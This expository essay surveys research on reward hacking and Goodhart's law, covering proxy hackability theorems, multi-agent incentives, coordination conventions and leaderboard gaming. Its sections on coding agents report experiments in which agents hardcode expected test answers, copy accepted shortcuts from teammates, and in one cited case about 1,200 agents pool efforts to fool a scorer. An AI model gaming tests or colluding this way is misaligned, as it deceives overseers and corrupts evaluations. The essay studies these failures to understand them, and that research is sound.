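The coding agent could raise its score and lower the total value with the same change. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked which proxies rule this out. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. They call a proxy hackable with respect to a goal if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the goal, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

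In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room, because leaving out the kitchen can then create ties but can't reverse a ranking.

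That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one plan is to clean only the attic, and another is to clean the kitchen for certain and the attic with a probability of 0.9. The proxy scores the first plan higher, at 1 against 0.9, but the second plan has the higher true value, at 1.9 against 1.

The main theorem generalises this to any environment with finitely many situations and actions, where every situation is reachable. It applies whenever the available policies include an open set, which roughly means some policy and every slight variation of it. An unhackable proxy must then rank all the policies exactly as the goal does, unless the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same value. This is because the proxy and the goal are both weighted sums of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If their weights point in different directions, some small change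 in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies, some unhackable proxy exists that differs from the goal and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small omission in that theorem by requiring that the policies' average action counts not all lie on a single line. If they did, a proxy could only rise with the goal, fall as the goal rises, or stay constant. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still contain open sets.

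The theorem shows only that gaming is possible. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts every reversal equally. A dishwashing robot's proxy would count as hackable if solving climate change earned the robot a low score despite its very high true value, but nobody would expect training to find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the definition too restrictive and instead judges a proxy by its correlation with the goal. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against gaming for almost every practical score, but it does not establish how much harm optimising the score would do.

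### When over-optimising is useless and when it does harm

The answer depends partly on the score's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring candidates. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to about zero and strong if it becomes negative.

They find the weak form when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution. When such an error exceeds some level, the expected excess is the same whatever the level. Beyond a certain threshold, stricter selection therefore raises scores but leaves the average goal value unchanged.

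Power-law errors, in which extreme values are much more common, produce the strong form. If the frequency of errors of size x falls in proportion to x^(−β), a candidate with goal g that passes a high threshold m has an expected score of

m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

With β = 3.5 and a threshold of 4, passing candidates with a goal value of 0 have an average score of 6.67, while those with a goal value of 1 average 6. The worst candidates need larger errors to pass, and larger errors tend to overshoot the threshold by more. As the scorer raises the threshold, the average goal value of passing candidates rises, then falls back towards what a random choice would give.

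If errors are independent of the goal, over-optimising can lose everything the scorer had gained, but on average it can't do worse than choosing at random, because a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of passing. Majka and El-Mhamdi classify this case as weak because they define the weak and strong forms by what happens to the goal itself. In their strong form, the expected goal falls to its lowest possible value.

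That kind of harm requires errors that depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are more common for worse candidates. As selection tightens, the expected goal falls without limit. A scorer who checked only the average and variance of the errors would not detect the problem.

When errors depend on the goal, heavier tails also don't reliably mean more harm. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors go with low values of the goal. The expected goal above a high threshold m is roughly (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a higher b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and m = 10, raising b from 3 to 4 cuts the expected goal from about 0.01 to about 0.001, so the lighter tail does more harm.

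The coding agent shows that harm doesn't require extreme errors. Its score omits readability, so the error is largest in size when the code is most readable and zero when the agent puts no effort into readability. An agent that spends its full unit of effort scores highest by putting all of it into correctness. The total value is then 1, the lowest that full effort can produce.

Evidence on how heavy-tailed the errors are in real AI systems is limited. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a common safeguard, which penalises a model in training for moving away from its original behaviour. With heavy-tailed errors the penalty can fail, because a model can earn a high average reward from very rare outputs. If one answer in a thousand gets a mistaken reward of 10,000, the average rises by 10 while the other 999 answers stay the same. They prove that if the errors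 are light-tailed and independent of the goal, relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. They tested two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed rewards, though one test was ambiguous. They also doubt that errors are independent of the goal in practice.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from the tail results that strong Goodhart is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The first claim goes beyond the evidence, since the worst theoretical cases were deliberately constructed and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured showed little sign of heavy tails. The second is more convincing, because the breaking point depends on how errors behave at scores higher than any the developer has seen, and on whether those errors depend on the goal, which the developer can't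 measure directly.

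## Partners who share a goal or a score

A system's breaking point is harder to find when several agents push towards it at once. Even if they share a goal and none would cheat, they can pass that point together because each sees only its own part of the total. Manheim calls this accidental steering, in which several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them didn't anticipate, and their combined effect causes a failure that none would have caused alone.

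In one of Manheim's models, each agent chooses how much to do, and its own score is simply that amount. The agents have one goal in common. Leaving out a constant, the goal equals the sum of their actions while the sum stays within a limit, and minus the sum once it goes over. With five agents and a limit of 10, the outcomes are:

| Action of each agent | Own score of each agent | Sum of actions | Common goal |
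|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 10.5 | −10.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | −15 |

When all five agents move from 2 to 3, each agent's own score rises by half, but the value of their shared goal drops from 10 to −15.

Within the limit, one more point of an agent's score always adds one point to the goal, so data from that range would not reveal the problem. This is extremal failure, except that no agent has to do anything extreme. An agent can safely go as high as 10 if the other four are idle, but if they are each at 2, going to 2.1 is enough to ruin the result, and that agent's own score still rises as usual.

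Agents that share a goal have a reason to be careful, but they also need to know when to stop. If they know the limit and the number of agents, each can stop at 2, or at 1.8 to leave a margin. The margin loses them 1 point of the goal, while a slight overshoot loses about 20. A running total that everyone can see would solve the problem.

Manheim compares this to overfishing, where groups in different regions see only their local fish and the whole population collapses once the combined catch is too large. In another example, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. Neither case involves agents with a common goal, as Manheim acknowledges for the fishing groups, so the evidence that well-meaning partners fail this way comes from the model. Such failures are still plausible. In an earlier post, *(Some?) Possible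 Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim points out that an uncoordinated agent will usually find it easier and more rewarding to change something that others aren't changing. A group of such agents would spread out over many parts of a system, and nobody would be watching all of them.

### Allies who get in each other's way

Manheim uses the term coordination failure for agents that clash even though their goals are compatible. In the model, agents bid money for a fixed resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. The money they bid is no longer available for using the resource.

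Suppose two research agents each have 10 units of money and bid for time on one computer cluster. If both bid 1, each gets half the time and has 9 left for experiments. If both bid 5, each still gets half the time but has only 5 left.

Manheim goes further, using results from welfare economics to claim that agents overspend even when their goals are identical. Whether they do depends on what they know. Suppose each agent's result is the square root of the product of its remaining money and its share of the cluster, and both agents care only about the total. If both bid 1, the total is 4.24, and if both bid 5, it is 3.16. An agent that understands this and expects its partner to bid 5 does best to bid about 2.3. A partner that expects a bid of 2.3 does best to bid about 1.4. If they keep responding to each other, the bids shrink towards zero and the waste disappears.

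In this example, the waste lasts only if the agents don't realise that they share a goal, or if they have to bid before they can find out. Both are common among people. Manheim mentions scientists who would all benefit from each other's work but lose research time writing competing grant applications. Following the political economist Elinor Ostrom, Manheim adds that parties can coordinate only if they foresee or notice the conflict and have a reliable way to settle it. Agents with other aims may then exploit that mechanism.

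### Moral hazard in teams

Unlike the agents in the threshold model, which did too much, agents that share only a score are more likely to do too little, because each puts in all the effort for its own work but receives only part of the benefit. Economists call this moral hazard in teams, and the standard analysis is Holmstrom's 1982 paper of the same name.

For example, a team of four agents might have a score equal to the sum of their efforts. Each agent's payoff is its share of the score minus e²/2, where e is its effort. A little more effort adds 1 per unit to the team score and increases the amount subtracted by e per unit, so the team's total payoff is highest when each agent's effort is 1. If the agents split the score equally, however, each receives only a quarter of what it adds and stops at 0.25. The team then scores 1 instead of 4, and its total payoff is 0.875 instead of 2.

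An AI agent doesn't get tired, but it may have limited computing time that it could use for something else, which has the same effect.

A cleverer way of dividing the score wouldn't help. Holmstrom's theorem shows that if a rule depends only on the team's total output and distributes exactly that total, efficient effort is never an equilibrium, meaning a state in which no agent gains by changing its own effort alone. Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), which fill gaps in Holmstrom's proof, explain why. At the efficient level, an agent that slacks slightly saves effort worth about as much as the output the team loses. To deter it, the rule must cut its pay by at least that much. But nobody can see who slacked, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. With four agents, total pay would have to fall by about four times the lost output, but the amount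 available to share falls only by the lost output.

The theorem fails if the rule may withhold some of the output. In the example, each agent could receive 0.9 if the team score reaches 4 and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects the others to put in 1 gains 0.4 by doing the same and nothing by slacking. The rule pays out 3.6 of the 4 points, and somebody outside the team has to keep the rest. Holmstrom suggests that this gives firms with separate owners an advantage over partnerships. But if each agent expects the others to do nothing, it will do nothing too, because the effort of reaching 4 alone would subtract 8 from its payoff and the reward would add only 0.9.

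Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmstrom's remedy doesn't work in general if the agents dislike risk, but that such teams can sometimes reach efficient effort without wasting output. They do this through a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent when the result is poor. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that when a team has several measures of output and each of its n agents makes one choice, an efficient rule that hands out everything almost always exists if the number of measures is greater than n/(n − 1). For four agents the threshold is 1.33, so two measures are enough. A developer who records both the pass rate and the running time of a team's program might therefore be able to deter slacking that the pass rate alone would hide.

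Developers of AI systems have the simpler option of giving every agent the whole team score, because points cost them no money. Each agent then gains a full point for every point it adds, and effort returns to 1.

The same change makes gaming more attractive. Suppose a flaw in the tests adds b to the team score. When four agents split the score, the flaw is worth b/4 to each and b to the group. When each receives the whole score, it is worth b to each and 4b to the group. If b is 0.2 and finding the flaw takes one agent effort equivalent to 0.5 points, no agent would look for it alone, but the group would gain 0.8. Agents can have this joint interest without a team score. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a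 test pooled their efforts to fool the program that scored them all.

### Difference rewards

A team score is also hard to learn from. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes an experiment in which 168 agents each chose a night to go out and learned from a reward. If they all receive the same reward, an agent can hardly tell what its own choice contributed. If the agents' contributions were independent and equally variable, each would account for only 0.6% of the variation in the total.

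The researchers David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed paying each agent the difference it makes. A difference reward is

D = G(everyone) − G(everyone except this agent),

where G is the team score. In practice, the scorer often replaces the agent's action with some fixed default instead of deleting the agent. Wolpert and Tumer called this version the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees the world as it would be if he had never been born. Another version subtracts what the team would score on average over all the actions the agent might have taken.

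The second term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent can raise D only by raising G. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* calls such rewards factored. They are also easier to learn from, because subtracting the second term removes much of the variation that other agents cause. Each of the four agents above has a difference reward equal to its own effort, so each puts in 1, and the rewards add up to exactly the team score. This doesn't contradict Holmstrom's theorem, which covers rules based only on the total, because calculating difference rewards also requires knowing what the team would have achieved without each agent.

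The effect on gaming depends on how many agents it takes to exploit the flaw:

| What each agent receives | Effort of each | Team score minus effort costs | Group's gain from a flaw one agent can exploit | Group's gain from a flaw that needs all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the team score | 0.25 | 0.875 | b | b |
| The whole team score | 1 | 2 | 4b | 4b |
| Its difference reward | 1 | 2 | b | 4b |

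If one agent can exploit the flaw alone, only that agent gains, because the flaw would still raise the score if any of the others were absent. If exploiting it takes all four agents, removing any one would lose b, so the rule credits each with the full b.

Difference rewards therefore weaken agents' common interest in small tricks but not in joint ones. Their guarantee was not meant to cover joint action. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* defines a factored system by what happens when one agent changes at a time, and explicitly excludes simultaneous changes by several agents. Suppose a test has two safeguards, and faking a pass means getting round both. An agent that gets round only one gains nothing, but two agents that together get round both gain b each. Forecasters who coordinate their answers to raise a joint score exploit the same gap.

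More fundamentally, difference rewards align each agent with the team score rather than the goal that score is meant to measure, so any flaw in the score carries over into each agent's reward.

Scoring each agent by how much worse the team would do without it can also give no credit for useful work. If two agents independently find the same bug, the team would still have found it with either one absent, so both receive nothing. Removing an agent may also change what the others do. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* assumes, roughly, that an agent's absence wouldn't affect the rest of the system, and offers no assurance when this is false.

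That assumption is doubtful for teams of language models, which read and build on each other's messages. If a planning agent had written nothing, the agents after it would have written something else. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) reruns the team from the point just before a message, substitutes a different message, and compares the outcomes. This measures the message's effect instead of predicting it, but requires extra runs. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes this kind of credit as a desirable cure for free-riding but too computationally demanding to estimate directly for long texts, and uses simpler approximations. Predicting credit separately for each agent can also miss interactions between their contributions. *COSAC* (2026) includes a test for such interactions based on exclusive-or, a rule under which the value of one agent's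 choice depends entirely on the other's.

### Private conventions between trained partners

A high team score may show only that the partners suit each other. The card game Hanabi has been a standard test of this. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give a limited number of hints about colour or number. Together they score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Since hints are scarce, good players agree on extra meanings for them.

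Researchers usually trained Hanabi agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. In cross-play, agents from separate training runs play together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that one leading method averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Each run had produced its own signalling code. In one pairing, an agent gave a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner interpreted it as an instruction to play the second.

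A game with ten levers shows how this happens. Two players each pull a lever without communicating, and they earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time. When two such agents from different runs meet, they have only a 1/9 chance of matching, so they earn 0.11 on average. They should have chosen the tenth lever, the only one a stranger could also single out, but self-play rules it out because it scores slightly less.

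Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, trains an agent with partners for whom the game's interchangeable parts, such as the colours in Hanabi, have been shuffled. A code that relies on a particular colour then stops working during training, and the agent learns something else. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) instead has agents interpret each other's moves without assuming any convention. The Hanabi scores were:

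| Method | Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading self-play method, 2020 | 2 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| The same with Other-Play and an extra prediction task | 2 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Other-Play | 3 | 23.98 | 17.36 |
| Off-Belief Learning, basic version | 3 | 20.52 | 20.41 |

Someone choosing between the three-player agents by self-play score would pick Other-Play, which scores more than three points higher, but it is the worse partner for a stranger by about the same margin. This happens without any cheating, because the self-play score measures skill plus familiarity, and training increases whichever is easier to increase.

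Cross-play is a better proxy, but it can also mislead. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two agents. The players averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its success with similar agents did not carry over to people. *The Convention Gap* (2026) reviews similar findings, including one that people preferred agents with hand-written rules to trained agents with similar scores.

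### Language models as partners

There is mixed evidence that language models learn people's conventions from the human text they are trained on. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) combined a stronger and a weaker language model in Hanabi teams. Teams of only the stronger model averaged 14.9, and teams of only the weaker one averaged 11.3. The mixed teams seemed to score in between, and their scores did not collapse as those of the older trained agents had.

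Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used much simpler games to see where coordination fails. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob. She can switch a light on or off as a signal to Bob at no penalty, remove the wall for a 5-point penalty, or end the game for 1 point. The pair gains 10 points if Bob names the animal correctly and loses 10 if he gets it wrong, or he can opt out for 0.5 points. If they have agreed on what the light means, they can score 10 every time. Without an agreement, a guess based on the light scores 0 on average, and the best plan is to remove the wall and score 5.

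Most of the models used the light. As Alice, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote that nothing favoured either meaning, then used "on" for the cat, reasoning that "on" usually means the first option. As Bob, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 interpreted "on" as naturally meaning the dog. Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. The rate at which GPT-5.2 removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%, though it had no consistent convention for its copy to follow. Some smaller models, including Qwen3-14B, found the safe plan without help.

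A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the agents to remove the wall consistently. In the wider set of nine games, the instruction reduced failures in six for one model and five for another. It also made agents too cautious in games where they had time to develop a convention as they played.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month by an overlapping group, reached a more favourable conclusion about newer systems. Coding agents were asked to write programs that play cooperative games. They were told to aim for good results with independently written partners, but could test their programs only in self-play. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, conventional self-play training had scored 145 in self-play and −81 in cross-play. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 in self-play and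 172 in cross-play. In the hardest-to-remember version of the card game Yokai, they scored 7.1 and 6.9 respectively, against 5.7 for a small sample of human pairs.

A gap remained on another Overcooked layout, where Claude Opus 5 scored 209 in self-play but 120 in cross-play. In Hanabi, once the coding agents had a written description of human players' conventions, their programs played better with a bot that follows those conventions than earlier methods did. But the programs scored lower than the best trained agents in both self-play and cross-play.

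Chirra and colleagues credit the progress mainly to more capable models, and they found that better models wrote better partners. But their agents could also run and revise their programs, while the code-writing agents in Hayler and colleagues' study had only one attempt. Hayler and colleagues also found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Capability probably helps an agent that can experiment and is clearly told to plan for strangers, but it doesn't reliably help one that has to make a single choice.

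### Shortcuts that spread between agents

Partners can also pass on ways of gaming a score. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, published in November 2026 by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, studies how this happens among coding agents. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs or to tamper with the tests. An honest agent could submit code that failed, or stop and report the problem.

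When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file that listed their teammates' submissions from the previous round. The file labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted shortcut, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work.

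Each agent was scored on its own submission and gained nothing if a teammate's was accepted, so a shared score can't explain the spread. The agents did share a record of what the scorer had accepted.

The 94% and 4% probably overstate the effect of seeing a shortcut. They appear to come from the live teams, where agents weren't randomly assigned to see one. When a problem is easier to cheat on, an agent is more likely both to see a shortcut and to take one. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted shortcuts were in the file. Increasing the number from zero to one raised rule-breaking from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect is still very large, but Luna's starting rate was well above the earlier 4%.

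That starting point depended heavily on whether agents were told, in one sentence, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty file and no such sentence, 4 of 68 team agents broke the rule. When Vaid gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 did. The sentence also explains why a third of the agents in the live teams broke the rule in the first round, before they had seen anyone else do it.

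Vaid suggests that an accepted shortcut acts as permission, much as people litter more where others have littered. It also supplies a method, since it is working code for a test that honest code can't pass. The experiments support both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, which suggests that approval matters but doesn't account for all the copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 shortcuts, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them broke the rule. Rejecting a shortcut is therefore not enough to prevent further rule-breaking if other agents can still read it.

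Warnings worked better when the shortcut had not already been labeled as accepted. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, only 20% of agents broke the rule if the file carried no labels. If labels in the file already marked the shortcut as accepted, 82% broke the rule despite the same warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In networks where honest agents kept silent, the share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted shortcut to 30% three rounds later. Where they posted warnings, it was 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating carried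 over more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted shortcut cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. This effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

Vaid planted the first shortcut in most of the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and about 80% of the agents ran on a single model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never broke the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted shortcut. The result held for every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and for two small open models, but it is not a general law about AI agents.

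A second randomised study from the same month found a much smaller average effect. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, formed 420 teams of three agents using seven models, and added a scripted fourth member to each. Each agent had its own impossible coding task. When the scripted teammate said nothing, 62.9% of agents cheated. When it said in the chat that it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone did so, 66.2% cheated. When it said that it had followed the specification and reported the bad test, 55.7% cheated.

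Much of the contrast with Vaid comes from models that had no room to change. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated almost every time. GPT-5.6 Sol never read the message, because it submitted its work as soon as the tests passed. The other three models cheated 80% of the time on average with a silent teammate, 88% with a cheating one and 64% with an honest one.

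The teammates also offered different things. In Ozer and colleagues' study, an agent read a claim about someone else's task, while in Vaid's it saw code that worked on its own task, often with a label showing that the scorer had accepted it. Vaid found that a chat message from the cheater recommending the shortcut made no difference when the code was already visible; 53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 without it. Talk alone seems to influence agents much less than a working example that the scorer has accepted.

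Even so, some agents in Ozer and colleagues' study adopted the excuse. Of those that cheated after a teammate's scripted boast, 13.7% described cheating as normal in their own words, compared with 3.4% of those that cheated with a silent teammate. Several called it the team's norm after a single message. The honest message changed behaviour more, most clearly in DeepSeek V4 Pro, where it reduced cheating from 78% to 45%.

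## Rivals ranked against one another

Unlike the agents in these experiments, which lost nothing when a teammate cheated, a rival loses when its competitor's score rises. Competition might therefore keep scores honest, but a rival can also respond by gaming the score, and a simple model shows when it will.

Suppose two equally good developers compete for a contract worth P, which a buyer gives to whichever has the higher test score. Each can work honestly or pay a cost c to game the test. Gaming beats honest work, and if both make the same choice, each wins half the time. One developer's average payoffs are:

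| | Rival works honestly | Rival games |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works honestly | P/2 | 0 |
| Developer games | P − c | P/2 − c |

Gaming changes a developer's payoff from P/2 to P − c against an honest rival, and from 0 to P/2 − c against a rival that games. Both changes are gains when c is less than P/2, which makes gaming the dominant choice, meaning the better one whatever the rival does. If the contract is worth P = 10 and gaming costs c = 2, two honest developers would average 5 each, but both game and average 3.

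If gaming adds the same amount to both scores, neither developer moves ahead. The buyer sees inflated scores in the right order, and the developers spend 4 between them for nothing, much like the people in Hennessy and Goodhart's model who all inflate their data equally.

The ranking changes when one developer is better at gaming. If two products would honestly score 80 and 75, and gaming adds 3 points to the first and 10 to the second, the weaker product wins 85 to 83. Unequal costs have a similar effect. If two developers are equally good but gaming costs one 6 and the other 2, only the second will game, and it will always win. A developer with scruples is in the same position as the one with the higher cost.

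With ten equally good developers and the same numbers, four would game the ranking, each for a quarter chance of the contract. A fifth developer who joined them would only break even. The four spend a total of 8 to win a prize of 10, and the six honest developers have no chance.

### How paired votes become ratings

Public rankings of language models create the same incentives, since customers and investors follow them. The best known is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one.

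Ranking models by their average win rate would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a skill θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

A program then finds the skill scores that make the recorded votes most likely. If model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, each winner's odds are 1.5 to 1. The predicted odds for A against C are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% chance of winning, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena reports skill on a scale borrowed from chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

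The top models are much closer than that. In March 2026, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li et al., 2026) noted that the first-ranked model would beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. That is a gap of about 56 rating points, or three per place, so a small error in a rating can move a model several places.

### Private tests and unequal access

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues audited Arena, covering 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers could enter many unnamed variants of a model, see how each scored, and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 such variants from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate board for models that interpret images. They found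 none from academic laboratories.

Meta had also entered a model that differed from the one it released. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this entry was customised to appeal to human voters (Willison, 2025). They added the released version to the site separately.

Singh and colleagues also found that developers had unequal access to data. Developers can collect the prompts from comparisons that include their models, which show what Arena's visitors ask for. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% in total. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily share for a model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

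To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks.

LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that their testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies tested more because they built more. They pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so a gain there doesn't establish a gain with human voters. They also said that open models made up 40.9% of the site's activity, not the 8.8% the audit implied.

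The audit and the operators barely disagree on that last point. The audit's low figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to the operators' number.

The defence that anyone may test variants is weaker. Small developers may not have known they could, and they have fewer variants to test. If every developer tested 27, their advantages would cancel out, as in the two-developer game, but the testing would still use up their resources and visitors' votes.

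### The best of 27

Testing many variants and publishing only the highest score raises the published score, even if the variants are equally good. Each variant's rating contains random error because it depends on a limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above its true level. The chance that at least one of 27 variants does so is 1 − 0.977^27, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard deviations above the variants' true level.

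Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling the operators, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, each plus or minus about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation of this error is about 11 points, and picking the best of 27 copies would add about 22 points to the score.

LMArena objected that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by choosing the higher score. Four other models ranked between the two copies, and Hays and colleagues note that Arena did not allow tied ranks when they wrote, so a lucky 17 points would still have improved a model's rank.

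The operators estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which is still worth nearly four places at three points per place. They added that the error shrinks as new visitors vote. If a variant starts with 3,000 lucky votes that put it 22 points too high, another 3,000 votes reduce the combined error to about 11, and later votes reduce it further. But a developer could still get its publicity in the first few days, before the error has shrunk much.

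Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggested much larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 from testing 20 in another. The operators replied that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated variants differed.

Variants often do differ, and then some of the gain is real. If the variants' true ratings and the noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will score about 28 points above the average. Half of that reflects a better model, by the same calculation as for regressional Goodhart. This supports the operators' view that testing helps developers find their best version. But "better" here means that visitors prefer it. If a variant wins because its developer customised it to please voters, the gain will persist in fresh votes.

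### Manipulated votes

People can also try to influence a ranking through the votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models for the ones that most affected the ranking. Reversing three votes, removing five, or adding nine new ones put a different model in first place. In a set of 10,501 votes about web development, 12 reversals were enough to change the top model. Random changes had almost no effect on the overall order.

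These numbers mostly reflect how close the leading models were. An outsider can't reverse other people's votes, and one who adds votes must first work out which unnamed model wrote each answer. The search also counted any change of leader, however narrow. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed about 13 times as many changes, on average, to move a model above its neighbour by more than the statistical uncertainty. A reader who treats close ratings as ties is therefore much harder to mislead than one who looks only at the order.

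### Copies of the same model

A developer that can't hide its weaker results may still benefit from publicly entering several nearly identical models. Each copy collects its own votes and so has its own chance of being lucky, which Hays and colleagues call the lottery-ticket effect. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

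A copy is also compared with every other model, which could help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues prove that this second effect is small when there are many votes. Given enough models and votes, a developer gains by adding a copy of any model that has a real but uncertain chance of coming first. They also simulated Arena as it stood on 1 January 2026, with voters who behaved exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and found that some models rose seven or more places after their developer added a single copy.

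Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models in advance. A model then cannot score higher than any model its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two identical copies, which score 1052 and 1069. Its best score is 1052 if it ranked the lower-scoring copy first, because the other copy is capped at 1052, and 1069 if it ranked the higher-scoring copy first. The developer always gets the score of the copy it ranked first, so entering a second copy brings no advantage.

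Developers may not always rank their models honestly. A company with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one might rank the open model first, so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't lower the open model's standing on the open-weight board. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each board, or only where the statistical margins overlap.

Copies of a model can distort ratings even when there is no noise. Suppose that model A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each wins half of its comparisons. If someone enters a second copy of B, which ties with the first, A wins two of its three comparisons and C wins only one. A moves to the top and C to the bottom, although no model has changed. Repeated prompts can have a similar effect by favouring whichever model handles them best.

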